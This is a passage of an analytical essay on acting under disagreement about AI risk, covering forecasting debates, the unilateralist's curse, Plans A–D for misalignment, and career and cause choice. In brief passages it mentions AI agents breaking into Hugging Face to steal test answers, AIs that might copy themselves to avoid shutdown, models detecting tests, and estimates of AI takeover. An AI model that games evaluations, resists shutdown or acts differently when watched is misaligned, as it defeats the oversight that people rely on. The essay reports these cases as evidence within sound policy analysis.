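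That is weak support for ignorance as the main cause. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated was 0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. People may also read about AI safety because they are already worried. Having people read the passages was a more direct test, and it changed their opinions little, if at all. But a short passage can teach only a little, and only 87 people got far enough to answer the later questions.

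### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a much longer exchange between eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over the eight weeks, the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (FRI, 2024) describes the exchange, and Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later published the study in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

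At the start, the median worried participant gave AI a 25% chance of causing human extinction or an irreversible collapse by 2100, and the median sceptic gave it 0.1%. By the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. Some of the worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the public reaction to GPT-4, not to the sceptics' arguments. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap.

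The researchers also asked which questions, if resolved before 2030, would most narrow the gap between the groups. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap on average. In FRI's illustration of a good question of this kind, the alarming result would more than triple a sceptic's estimate, from 1% to about 3.4%, which is still below the 5% threshold for the licensing measure.

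The two groups disagreed less about whether AI would eventually do great harm than about when. The worried participants gave a 40% chance of a very bad outcome, such as extinction or a collapse in well-being, within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. But the worried participants expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. This difference in timing strongly affects the case for a slowdown. If the danger is four centuries away, delaying AI now would lead to deaths and probably do little for safety that later generations couldn't do better.

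FRI traced part of the gap to broader differences in worldview. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The worried participants started from the fact that other species often went extinct after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on a continent.

One sceptic argued that the same policy was called for whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%, because both were far too high. That is right for measures with few drawbacks, such as disclosure rules, but wrong for the licensing measure, which would do harm if the chance were 1% and good if it were 25%.

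### What more evidence could settle

Some of the disagreement may come from how people interpret the question. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* gives the example of a die that has a star on one face and may have stars on up to three others. Given the same evidence, someone who counts only the known star puts the chance of rolling a star at one in six, and someone who counts every possible star puts it at four in six. Experts who quote very different probabilities of catastrophe may be doing something similar, and asking them for their lowest and highest defensible figures would help show how often this happens.

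Whether AI systems develop goals of their own is a factual question, and evidence is accumulating. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 didn't behave like tools that people can always control, though stealing test answers is far less extreme than trying to take over the world. FRI could ask its 22 participants again to see whether the incident changed their estimates. AI has also advanced faster since 2023 than most forecasters expected, which counts against the sceptics' assumption of slow change.

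The speed of safety progress may be more useful to know than the size of the risk. If a year of work removed 40% of the risk, everyone in the table on delay should support waiting, whatever they think about future generations, but nobody should if it removed less than 0.1%. Researchers can't directly observe the share of risk removed, but they could measure how much less often each new model fails than the last on equally demanding tests. Such tests might miss the failures that matter most, especially if a model detects that it is being tested.

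No experiment can show how much a person who may be born in 500 years should count, or whether a lasting dictatorship is worse than extinction. Arguments sometimes change people's minds about such questions, but better forecasts won't. Evidence also won't settle a disagreement between an 80-year-old who hopes for a cure and a 20-year-old who has time to wait for one.

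## How to act when people who share the concern disagree

People with the same values can study the same evidence about AI and reach opposite conclusions. Each still has to decide how to vote, where to give money or which job to take, knowing that thoughtful people who fear the same catastrophe think the choice is a mistake. That disagreement could be a reason to change one's mind, to hold back from acting alone, or to bargain with those who disagree.

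### Whether to move towards other people's views

Philosophers call two people epistemic peers on a question if they know the evidence equally well and are equally good at judging it. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the "equal weight view", that a person should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as their own. He thinks that denying this is absurd, because someone who sided with themselves in a hundred disagreements with a peer would come to believe that the peer had made most of the mistakes, with no evidence except that they had disagreed.

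Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, treats disagreement as good news, because people reason imperfectly and a peer's different answer gives them a chance to catch an error. In his example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out each diner's share of a restaurant bill. If one gets $43 and the other $45, both should become much less confident in their answers. If the second friend had said $450, more than the whole bill, the first could safely have stuck to $43.

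Moving towards a critic's view can weaken the case for an effort without reversing it. Suppose an advocate thinks a campaign has a 65% chance of lowering existential risk by some amount m and a 35% chance of raising it by m, while an equally informed critic puts the chance of lowering it at 45%. If both move to 55%, the advocate's estimate of the expected benefit falls from 0.3m to 0.1m. The campaign still has a positive expected benefit, but a safer project might now be a better use of the money.

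Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, objects that the equal weight view ignores what the evidence supports. On that view, if two people are both irrationally confident, their confidence becomes reasonable merely because they share it. And if one person has judged the evidence correctly and the other hasn't, it seems wrong to ask both to change their views by the same amount. Kelly thinks a rational response depends on both the original evidence and what other people make of it. In an earlier paper, *The epistemic significance of disagreement*, he denied that known disagreement is a good reason for scepticism, though he admitted to being somewhat unsettled that so many people disagreed with him about this. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, explores a related problem for the equal weight view. Not everyone believes the view, so it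 seems that anyone who does must become less confident in it.

Kelly's view is hard to apply, because people who have misjudged the evidence usually feel as sure as people who have judged it well. But the two views differ less in practice when evidence is thin. Nobody has a tested theory of what superintelligent AI would do, so other people's opinions make up a larger share of the available evidence, even for someone who agrees with Kelly.

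### Who counts as a peer on AI

Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, on a book by the philosopher Jonathan Matheson, contrasts the tidy cases in the literature on disagreement with everyday disagreements, in which people have shared only some of their evidence and it is unclear who can judge better. Disagreements about AI are an extreme example of the everyday kind. Employees of frontier companies have seen models that outsiders haven't, but they also own shares, which may bias them. Track records would help, but the Forecasting Research Institute found no clear relationship between forecasters' short-range accuracy and their estimates of existential risk.

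People who disagree about AI also tend to disagree about related questions, such as how quickly the world changes and how far to trust a long chain of argument. Each side can therefore cite the other's supposed errors on those questions as reasons to think it less reliable. Elga uses this feature of real disputes to answer the worry that his view would force people to suspend judgement about almost everything interesting. The published version, *Reflection and disagreement* (2007), also extends the view to people who are better or worse judges than oneself. Citing related disagreements saves the view from absurdity, but it makes critics very easy to dismiss. People who put the risk at 50% and people who put it at 0.1% may each find the other's estimate as plainly absurd as the $450 answer.

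Counting how many people hold each view also does little to resolve a disagreement. If ten people formed their opinion by reading the same essay, they provide little more evidence than one. Even two people who fully accept each other as peers need a way to combine their estimates. If one puts the chance of losing control at 0.1% and the other at 50%, the average is about 25%. The geometric mean of their odds, 1 to 999 and 1 to 1, is about 1 to 32, or 3%. The licensing measure that broke even at 5% would be worth adopting at 25% but not at 3%.

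A person can reasonably shift their view partway towards that of informed critics, and further if the critics give reasons the person had not considered. How far is a matter of judgement, and there is no formula in the philosophical literature.

### The unilateralist's curse

Disagreement matters in a different way when any one of several people can act alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian landowner. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 Austin imported a dozen or two, reportedly thinking they could do little harm, and rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland. He didn't need the agreement of other landowners, however many of them would have thought this a bad idea.

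In their model, everyone wants what is best for all and nobody is biased. Each person estimates the value of an act with a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. Suppose the act is truly worth −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A person will think the act good only if their error is greater than +1, which has a probability of about 16%. If ten people judge independently, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

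1 − (1 − 0.16)¹⁰ ≈ 82%.

It is about 50% with four people and about 97% with twenty. The decision falls to whoever is most optimistic, and the most optimistic of many estimates is usually too high. Auction theorists call the same effect the winner's curse, because the highest bidder tends to have overestimated what the goods are worth.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone. They can pool their information, hold a vote, let one person decide for everyone, or each demand a higher estimate before acting. With ten people, the same assumptions give these results for a harmful act and an equally beneficial one:

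| Rule | Act worth −1 goes ahead | Act worth +1 goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act on an estimate above 0 | 82% | almost 100% |
| Anyone may act on an estimate above 1 | 21% | 99.9% |
| One person, chosen in advance, decides | 16% | 84% |
| At least six of the ten must approve | 0.2% | 99% |
| All ten must approve | almost 0% | 18% |

A vote does best overall, because it stops nearly every harmful act and few beneficial ones. The higher bar lets more harmful acts through, but it stops hardly any beneficial ones and requires no communication, which helps when people don't know who else could act or when discussing the idea would spread dangerous information. Someone who can't hold a vote can also imagine one, and act only if they expect that a majority of those able to act would approve. Bostrom and colleagues sum up the attitude as "comply in action, defy in thought", meaning that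 a person can defer to the group while still believing it is wrong.

There are precedents for a group decision. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar in February 1975.

### What the remedies can block

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people cite the unilateralist's curse "especially when they want to keep someone else from doing something", and that many admired acts in history were unilateral. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers presumably opposed a leak, so an imaginary vote among them would have kept the papers secret.

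The table, in which a majority lets 99% of beneficial acts through, answers this objection only if the group has no shared bias. Suppose all ten people are too cautious by two units, perhaps because they have the same employer. An act worth +1 then looks to them, on average, like an act worth −1. A majority would approve it about once in 500 cases, while at least one of the ten would be willing to do it alone 82% of the time. When a group shares a strong bias toward caution, the unilateralist's curse therefore helps, because it lets through beneficial acts that a majority would block.

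Bostrom and colleagues accept that unilateral acts may have done more good than harm in the past, when most people were too deferential to authority. But they suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures. In Ellsberg's case, a vote that included outsiders might have gone differently from a vote among insiders. Who votes is just as important with AI, because a vote among the companies able to build superintelligence would leave out everyone who had decided it was too dangerous to try.

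Deference can also reward inaction. Someone who waits for a majority that nobody is organising has in effect voted no, and is seldom blamed for what follows. In the model, inaction has a value of exactly zero, but AI companies continue their work while everyone else deliberates. The curse also applies to those companies. If ten developers each judge alone whether a dangerous system is safe enough to launch, the most optimistic one decides for everybody. Anyone who uses the argument against a lone campaigner should apply it at least as firmly to a lone developer.

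*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* points out that the curse affects people who take their own estimate at face value, not everyone who can act alone. People who allow for the likelihood that they are the most optimistic already apply the higher bar. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, if good and bad acts are equally common, the best bar is an estimated value of 0.54 when two people can act and 1 when four can. People who overestimate how many others could act will set the bar too high. Someone who is the only one able to act, but demands an estimate above 1, will perform an act worth +1 only half the time, instead of 84% of the time.

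### Acts that one person can take and acts that need many

The case for holding back is strongest when one person can act alone and nobody can undo the result. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model or a recipe for a pathogen meets both conditions. Founding an AI company comes close, since it takes only a few people who believe in it, and rivals may respond by speeding up.

Most efforts to reduce AI risk don't let one person make an irreversible decision for everyone else. A donor who funds an unusual research project can stop next year, and other people can ignore the results. A campaigner for a new law has to persuade a legislature, so the decision is already put to a vote. The campaigner can still do irreversible damage by turning one party against the cause, but for ordinary research and advocacy, the unilateralist's curse is a weak reason to give up when most colleagues are doubtful.

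Acts that need everyone's consent have the opposite problem. If ten governments must all ratify a treaty worth +1, and each judges it with random error of the same size, the chance that at least one refuses is again 82%. If only two must agree, the chance falls to 29%. Governments also pursue their own interests, which makes refusal more likely. This is a reason to prefer agreements that take effect once the few most important countries have joined and let others join later.

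### When a portfolio hedges and when it cancels out

People who can't agree on one plan can pursue several. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* calls for plans that cover several possible futures, and singles out a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher that describes four of them and the conditions for success in each. Barnett and Scher favour building the ability to halt AI development and then using it. In the post's interpretation, this plan depends on the fewest conditions. But a plan with fewer conditions isn't necessarily more likely to succeed. A plan that needs one condition with a 5% chance of being met is less likely to work than a plan that needs three independent conditions with a 50% chance each.

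Splitting money between approaches makes sense when each additional dollar achieves less than the one before. Suppose a fund has 100 units to spend, and two equally plausible views of AI each recommend a different kind of work. If the benefit of the right kind of work is the square root of what the fund spends on it, spending everything on one kind achieves 10 with a 50% chance, or 5 on average. An even split achieves about 7 whichever view is right. A small donor has less reason to split, because ten thousand dollars hardly changes what the next dollar will achieve. The donor can give it all to whatever the field as a whole neglects most.

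Splitting resources among approaches works only if the approaches don't undo each other. Research on models' inner workings and research on verifying treaties are useful in different futures, and neither undoes the other. But suppose a donor gives $1 million to a careful AI company and $1 million to a campaign to shut it down. If the first gift raises the company's chance of leading the field from 30% to 31% and the second lowers it back to 30%, the donor has spent $2 million without changing that chance. The gifts may still have other benefits, such as the company's published research or the campaign's effect on public opinion, but the donor could have paid for either more cheaply.

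The same two gifts could support each other if the campaign wanted a law binding every developer. The company could then develop safety measures that the law would require, as Karnofsky hopes. Before funding both sides of a dispute, a donor can ask whether one side's success would make the other's work more useful or undo it.

Donors acting separately can also cancel out each other's spending, as the rival groups partly did when they spent $27 million on the Bores primary. Neither side can safely stop spending alone, but they could agree to stop together.

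### Trades between people who disagree

The philosopher Toby Ord calls such agreements moral trade. In *Moral Trade* (2015), he considers two people who would give to opposite sides of a dispute such as gun control. If both instead give the money to a charity they both admire, each thinks the result is better, and neither has to change their mind. Other trades work because people differ in how much they care about each issue, so each side can give up something it values less in return for something it values more.

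A campaign for a slowdown and an AI company might make such a bargain. The scores here are invented:

| Concession | Worth to the campaign | Worth to the company |
|---|---|---|
| The company accepts a legal limit on self-improving AI | +10 | −4 |
| The campaign stops opposing the sale of existing models | −1 | +6 |
| Both | +9 | +2 |

People who most fear losing control of AI and people who most fear concentrated power could make a similar trade. The first group might accept an expiry date and court review for a licensing law, and the second might then accept the licences, though each would still think the other's main worry overblown.

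Ord says a trade requires each party to trust that the other will keep the bargain and that it wouldn't have made the concession anyway. Both kinds of trust are difficult with AI. The company in the table might have planned to accept the limit already, and might change its policy later, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. A law or a public contract can help with broken promises, but neither shows what the company would have done without the deal. A group that expects something in return for concessions also has a reason to exaggerate its demands.

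### Plans that depend on political will

Some disagreements about strategy are really about how much governments and companies will be willing to do. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research laid out a different plan for each level of willingness:

- Plan A: governments reach a strong international agreement, slow AI development for years and invest heavily in safety.
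- Plan B: the US government makes its companies' lead a national security priority, which buys perhaps one to three years for safety work.
- Plan C: the leading company spends its own lead, probably some months, on safety.
- Plan D: the leading company won't do so, and a small number of worried employees do what they can.

He estimated the risk of an AI takeover at about 7% under Plan A and 45% under Plan D. The difference between these estimates implies that political will could matter more than any single research result, although they are one person's judgement. He later estimated the risk at about 19% for a similar Plan A.

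Greenblatt later co-wrote the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It uses the same letters for its plans, but its Plan B includes sabotaging China's AI programme. In *What Is AI 2040?*, Hamamoto (2026) reports co-author Eli Lifland's estimates of the chance that each plan avoids an AI takeover. Hamamoto also reports the range of odds that five co-authors gave for each plan happening.

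| Plan | Chance of avoiding AI takeover | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | 72% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China's programme, spend the lead on safety | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | 45% | 8–25% |
| C: leading company spends its lead | 40% | 10–20% |
| D: race | 25% | 25–50% |

Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact figures, but they are still useful for comparing two kinds of work. An effort that shifts one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A lowers the overall risk of takeover by 0.47 points. An effort that makes Plan D one point safer lowers the overall risk by 0.25 to 0.5 points, because Plan D is 25–50% likely. A campaigner who can do the first is therefore about as valuable as a researcher who can do the second, and neither has to think the other is wasting time. They should compare how hard it is to gain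 a point in each case, which the table doesn't show.

Preparing for several plans is a good hedge when the same work helps in all of them. A cheap, reliable way to monitor AI agents would be useful to a few worried employees and to an international inspectorate. But sabotaging Chinese data centres for Plan B would wreck the cooperation that Plan A requires. A government would also have to choose between conflicting proposals for handling the same research. Plan A would make almost all AI research public so that rivals and auditors could check it, while a reader who replied to the AI Futures Project wanted criminal penalties for spreading new methods.

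*AI 2040* also includes Plan S, an indefinite halt, which co-author Daniel Kokotajlo said might be better than Plan A. A participant in *What's the plan for Plan A legislation* argued that political momentum in 2026 favoured Plan S and that advocates should use that momentum. Lifland prefers Plan A largely because he sees a 35–40% chance that any deal will collapse or lose its force within five years, and by then Plan A would have used better AI systems to produce more safety research than Plan S. Supporters of Plan S reply that it would be easier for regulators, who would not have to keep judging which new systems are safe.

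The two camps can work together for some time without settling this. In the scenario, Plan A begins with a count of the world's AI chips and a pause on new training, which supporters of Plan S would also want. They would have to face the disagreement when someone drafted the law. A law that lets training resume automatically unless regulators object would enact Plan A, while one that bans training until legislators vote to lift the ban would enact Plan S.

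### Whether seeking influence provokes resistance

All these plans require somebody to gain influence. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), Richard Ngo argues that AI safety advocates are unusually prone to strategies that increase their own power, whatever their motives. They raise large sums, seek jobs in governments and companies, recruit students, prefer to hire people who share their concern, and try to keep research and models from being released. Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, attributes this to their sense of urgency and their focus on results and on elites.

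Second, he claims that the world resists people who seem to be seeking power, even if they have good arguments, because power-seekers have good arguments too. His examples are attacks on billionaire philanthropy, journalism that portrays AI safety as a conspiracy, and a movement for faster, open AI development. Third, he expects the results of such strategies to vary more, because as more people realise that control over AI is a form of power, those who are best at winning power struggles will join in.

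Ngo recommends more work that the public can recognise as legitimate, such as informing people and designing safeguards against concentrated power. He would also put more weight on whether officials are competent than on whether they are already worried about AI, since the dangers will become more obvious. He warns most strongly against people believing it is their job to "ensure" a good outcome, because someone who believes this tries to control everyone who might spoil the plan, meets resistance, and then seeks more control. Ngo suggests contributing in ways that make a good outcome more likely if the rest of the world cooperates.

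Some later events fit his account. When Amodei proposed that leading companies coordinate a slowdown, critics soon asked who would write the rules and who would profit. If Nathan Calvin is right that Bores gained support because the AI industry attacked him, the industry meets this resistance as well as safety advocates.

But a list of hostile reactions doesn't show that gentler tactics would have avoided them. Companies with billions of dollars at stake had reason to fight regulation however politely anyone proposed it. A commenter who later returned to Ngo's post argued that he and many of his readers had greatly underestimated how hard it is to keep a prominent issue from becoming partisan in the United States. On this view, advocates need public attention to get laws passed, and have to accept some of the polarisation it brings. Ngo's advice about competence also has a gap, because a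 capable official who doubts the danger may be very good at winning a race that advocates want to stop.

His advice is most useful for choosing between strategies that would achieve about the same thing. A disclosure law that anyone can use to check on AI companies gives its sponsors much less power than a new agency staffed by their friends, and opponents will notice the difference.

Advocates also weaken one another. A comment on *MIRI’s communications strategy, with the public and with us* warns that people who look like allies to outsiders "largely nullify each other's public communications" by calling one another wrong and perhaps bad, which gives everyone else an excuse to ignore them all. Pretending to agree would also do harm, because people can't learn from disagreements their colleagues hide. Supporters of Plans A and S could avoid both problems by campaigning together for the chip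 count and saying openly that they disagree about what should follow.

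## Whether the belief settles a choice of career or cause

Most people who worry about AI can decide only how to use their own time and money, not whether there is an international slowdown or a race. For many of them, the biggest decision is which job to take, and some conclude that they should work on AI risk.

### The argument and its premises

80,000 Hours makes the best-known version of the argument. Qureshi (2026), in *How artificial intelligence could create the world's biggest problems*, sets it out in five steps:

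1. AI could take over the work that people now do in the parts of the economy that matter most.
2. This could transform society as radically as the Industrial Revolution did.
3. The change could be extremely fast, especially if AI speeds up AI research.
4. A fast change would bring major challenges, including existential risks.
5. Work on these challenges is tractable but neglected.

Only the fifth step is about what one more person could achieve. There is fairly good evidence that the problem is neglected. A 2025 analysis counted 1,100 people working on existential risks from AI, and 80,000 Hours thinks the true figure is a few thousand, about as many as work for one large conservation charity. The evidence that the problem is tractable is weaker. The main reason given is that people choose how to design and deploy AI, so they have some influence over how things go. But people also choose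 whether to fight wars, and wars have proved hard to prevent, so having some influence over a problem doesn't make it tractable.

The argument also needs a premise about the person. An extra person can do the most good on problems that are big, solvable and neglected, as Todd argues in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, but not everyone would be good at the work. A simple formula combines the four premises:

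risk removed by one person = R × e ÷ N × f.

R is the size of the risk and N is the number of people already working on it. If a lasting 1% increase in N would remove 0.1% of the risk, e is 0.1. f is how well the person performs compared with the average. With a 10% risk, 3,000 people, an e of 0.1 and an average recruit, one career lowers the risk by a thirtieth of a basis point. If the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, that reduction would save about 27,000 lives in expectation, which explains the argument's appeal.

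The belief that AI may cause a catastrophe supplies only R, the probability of that catastrophe. Someone who puts R at 1% instead of 10% still gets an estimate of 2,700 lives saved. For someone who thinks more work would make matters worse, e is negative, and the same career leads to more deaths. The value of 0.1 is invented, and nobody has a good estimate.

Longtermists, who think that most of what matters morally lies in the far future, can make a stronger argument. AI may determine both whether humanity survives and how well it does afterwards, so some of them conclude that nearly all longtermists should work on it, even most of those who trained as biologists. But a larger risk doesn't make up for every difference in skill. The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated that AI is about three times as likely as engineered pandemics to cause an existential catastrophe. If the two fields were otherwise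 alike, a biologist who is four times as good at preventing pandemics as at reducing risk from AI should stay in biology. Supporters reply that AI work also needs managers, lawyers and writers, so few people would be that much worse at it. That is plausible for a new graduate, but less so for a virologist with twenty years of experience.

### What one person adds to a field

A new employee may add much less than the formula suggests, because someone else might have done the job nearly as well. Suppose the person hired would do ten units of useful work a year and the runner-up would have done nine. The field gains six units if the runner-up takes another safety job and does five units there, but only one if the runner-up leaves the field. The new employee's net contribution is that gain minus whatever good they would have done elsewhere.

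The number of applicants is weak evidence of how good the runner-up is. 80,000 Hours surveyed 91 organisations about its job board and found that the number of weaker candidates had grown since 2024, so an employer could receive hundreds of applications and still struggle to fill a post. Some groups also have more work than their staff can do. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, told Qureshi in May 2026 that METR had about 30 promising projects and enough staff for one or two a quarter. At that rate, METR would need about four to seven and a half years to finish them, so a capable recruit could probably add to its output without displacing anyone.

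Later recruits also tend to achieve less than earlier ones, who had the first choice of projects. If a field's results grow with the square root of its size, the next person adds only half as much as the average member, and doubling the field cuts what each new recruit adds by about 30%. New problems can offset this for a while. Karnofsky thinks there are far more well-defined safety projects now than a few years ago.

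### A year of training or a year of work

The value of a career also depends on how much of it comes before the events that people hope to influence. Consider a graduate who could start a junior safety job now and do one unit of useful work a year. Alternatively, she could train for a year and then do 1.3 units a year. These are her totals if the decisive events come after three years or after fifteen:

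| Time left | Start now | Train first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3 | 2.6 |
| 15 years | 15 | 18.2 |

With three years left, training is worthwhile only if it raises her yearly output by more than half, but with fifteen years left, a gain of about 7% is enough. If she thinks the two cases are equally likely, her expected output is 9 units if she starts now and 10.4 if she trains first.

She should start now if she puts the chance of the short horizon above 89%. At even odds, she should start now only if each unit of work is worth more than eight times as much on the short horizon as on the long one, perhaps because so few people would be ready to help. The example also assumes that she learns nothing on the job. If a year of work would teach her as much as a year of training, she should start now on either horizon.

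Some people at AI companies expect short timelines. Jack Clark, of Anthropic, has estimated a 60% chance that AI research will be automated by the end of 2028. Todd considers three scenarios, ranging from human-level AI by 2029 to a plateau that lasts for decades, and doesn't think everyone needs to base their plans on the first. A new graduate has little influence now but could have much more in fifteen years, when a senior official who is influential today may have retired.

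*Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* describes newcomers who expect AI to arrive soon and drop their other plans for urgent projects, often without the skills to add much. It advises them to write down how likely human-level AI is to arrive in 2027, 2032 and 2042, and to make a plan for each date. This helps because the date they think most likely may not be the one whose plan lets them contribute most. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* argues that uncertainty about dates matters even more for people who act together. An official can prepare for an early date and a graduate for a late one, so neither has to prepare for both.

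### Choosing by personal fit

Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that he usually advises people to gather several career options that could each plausibly be the best for the world, and then choose by personal fit and by how much energy they feel for the work. 80,000 Hours' current career guide, *How to find the right career for you*, gives similar advice to people who have several promising options and can't tell which would do the most good. It defines personal fit as how well someone expects to perform if they work at it, compared with the typical person in the field.

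Fit matters because performance varies so much. In one study of leading people in many fields, which the guide cites, the top 10% made about half of all contributions and the bottom half made about 15%. On average, someone in the top tenth contributed about 17 times as much as someone in the bottom half. Some of that difference is luck, and producing a lot of safety research doesn't necessarily reduce risk by much.

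Uncertainty about impact gives fit more weight. Suppose someone estimates that job A does three times as much good as job B. If real differences between such jobs are usually about twofold, and errors in estimating them are usually about fivefold, most of A's apparent advantage is probably error. A standard statistical correction multiplies the logarithm of the estimated ratio by

s² ÷ (s² + t²),

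where s is the typical size of the real differences and t is the typical size of the errors, both measured in logarithms. In this case the correction shrinks the threefold advantage to about 1.2. Someone who would be 1.5 times as good at job B should take job B. If errors were usually only twofold, A would keep an advantage of about 1.7, and the same person should take A.

Fit is hard to predict too. According to the research on hiring that 80,000 Hours cites, even the best method, a structured interview, has a correlation of 0.42 with later performance, which explains less than a fifth of the variation. Unstructured interviews, the method closest to a gut feeling, have a correlation of 0.19.

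People can test their fit for a field before they commit to an internship or a degree. They can read about it for a few hours, talk to people who work in it and try a project for one to four weeks. They learn something about how they perform at each step, but no similar series of steps would tell them whether their work lowers the risk of catastrophe. People who are a good fit for harmful work also do more harm, so fit can't replace a judgement about which options are worth considering.

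The advice is most open to abuse when people decide which jobs belong on the list. Someone who has always wanted to be a programmer will easily find reasons to include programming jobs, and can then choose one by fit with a clear conscience. One remedy is to draw up the list with someone with different tastes, before thinking about which job would be most fun.

Karnofsky defends giving weight to enjoyment. It scares him when people force themselves into theoretically high-impact jobs that they hate, and he fears that a community that encourages this will predictably make its members' lives worse. This is a good reason to turn down a miserable job, but a weaker reason to take the most pleasant of several tolerable ones.

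### The case for working on something else

Karnofsky thinks AI is probably the most important problem to work on, but not by orders of magnitude, because whether any given effort helps is so uncertain. He suggests that people who want a smaller but more reliable effect consider farm animal welfare or global poverty. He also doesn't think someone with an outstanding opportunity in one of those fields should drop it for mediocre AI work they dislike.

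Farm animal welfare and global health both have results that people can count. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* describes a campaign to persuade companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. The campaign cost about $85 million over ten years, or about nine cents for each of the roughly one billion hens it has spared from cages. In global health, a donation of about $3,000 to one of the best charities can save a child's life.

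Qureshi accepts that people can reasonably prioritize another problem, and that uncertainty about how much AI will change the world makes the comparison with factory farming harder. She answers people who want certainty by saying that guaranteeing some good is different from doing the most good one can, since a person who takes no risks may miss the best opportunities.

In 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities compared existential risk projects with other causes in numbers. It modelled twelve projects, each costing $100 million, which differed in how likely they were to have any effect, how likely that effect was to be good, and how much risk they removed if they succeeded. It converted all the benefits into years of healthy human life:

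| Use of money | Healthy years, or the equivalent, per $1,000 |
|---|---|
| Risk project averting 0.2 basis points per $1 billion | 13 |
| Malaria nets | 19 |
| Campaigns for caged hens, low weight on hens | 73 |
| Risk project averting 1.6 basis points per $1 billion | 188 |
| Risk project averting 7.2 basis points per $1 billion | 844 |
| Campaigns for caged hens, higher weight on hens | 1,132 |

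The fifth row shows the best project that Rethink Priorities didn't consider implausible. The result for hens depends mostly on how much a hen can suffer or enjoy life compared with a person. The higher weight for this capacity averages 0.29 of the human range if hens are conscious, and the lower weight is between 0.01 and 0.04.

Some of the model's other assumptions favour spending on animals or global health. It counts only people who live in the next 120 to 180 years, which leaves out the generations that longtermists care about most, and it assumes that money spent on animals or global health does little harm. Other assumptions favour risk projects. The model assumes that every risk project helps on average, and that a failure does less harm than a success does good.

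On these figures, each basis point of risk averted per $1 billion is worth about 118 healthy years per $1,000. At the higher weight, the hen campaigns are as good as a risk project that averts a basis point for about $100 million. At the low weight, they are as good as one that averts a basis point for about $1.6 billion.

By Sempere's estimates, safety research costs an average of about $7.4 million per basis point, which would make it about 14 times as good as the hen campaigns even at the higher moral weight for hens. Rethink Priorities would have considered that price implausibly low. If the Bores campaign had only a 51% chance of helping, it cost $210–260 million per basis point, which makes the hen campaigns better at the higher weight and worse at the lower one. So the comparison depends on two numbers that nobody knows well, the price of a basis point and the moral weight of a hen.

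Rethink Priorities also considered donors who are averse to their money achieving nothing or doing harm. Even a slight aversion of this kind made some projects to reduce existential risk worse than doing nothing, namely those with a 45% chance of raising the risk if they had any effect. Donors who most want to avoid the worst outcomes for the world should value projects to reduce existential risk more highly, because extinction is one of those outcomes.

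People who favour AI work can reply that other causes have unknown long-run effects too. Karnofsky agrees, and thinks that whether malaria nets help or harm future generations overall is also very close to 50/50. Even in the short run, the people saved by the nets will eat farmed animals, and the model left out such side effects.

The reply is correct, but it supports AI work only for people who judge every cause by its effects on the whole future. On that scale, bed nets and safety research are both almost as likely to do harm as good, and safety research probably has more at stake. Over the next few decades, nets clearly do good, while even Wiblin gave safety work odds of only about 60/40. It would be unfair to judge nets over decades and AI work over billions of years, but believing that AI is dangerous doesn't determine which period a person should care about.

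Expecting rapid AI progress affects the choice between causes other than AI. Wiblin suggested that AI might make cancer research ten or a hundred times faster from about 2030, which could make some of today's research seem wasted, whereas a future cure for malaria can't bring back a child who dies this year. Karnofsky loses interest in long, speculative bets, such as fifty-year science projects, because anyone willing to accept so much uncertainty could work on AI instead.

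He is more sympathetic to work that succeeds soon, partly because success can have unexpected benefits. When he was building GiveWell, people told him it was completely nuts to work on global health if he understood AI. He believes GiveWell's success later helped AI safety. This is one case, and he is judging his own career, but it shows that the critics were too sure.

### What the belief supports by itself

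Anyone who thinks AI may cause a catastrophe has a good reason to learn more about it. A few days of reading and conversation is a small commitment, and may help them find a job that suits them or a reason to stay where they are. They also have a reason to avoid doing clear harm, such as removing the safeguards from a dangerous model.

Todd suggests three ways to help without changing jobs: giving money, spreading accurate ideas about AI and building political support for a possible pause. These require less sacrifice than a new career but just as much judgement. A donor has to decide which groups do good, and a campaigner for a pause has to believe that it would lower the risk.

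A nurse who puts the existential risk from AI at 10% could spend a weekend reading about AI policy and a month of evenings on a small research project. If the project goes badly, she has lost only some free time. Even if it goes well, she still has to consider who would otherwise fill a policy job she might take, and how much good she would give up by leaving her patients.
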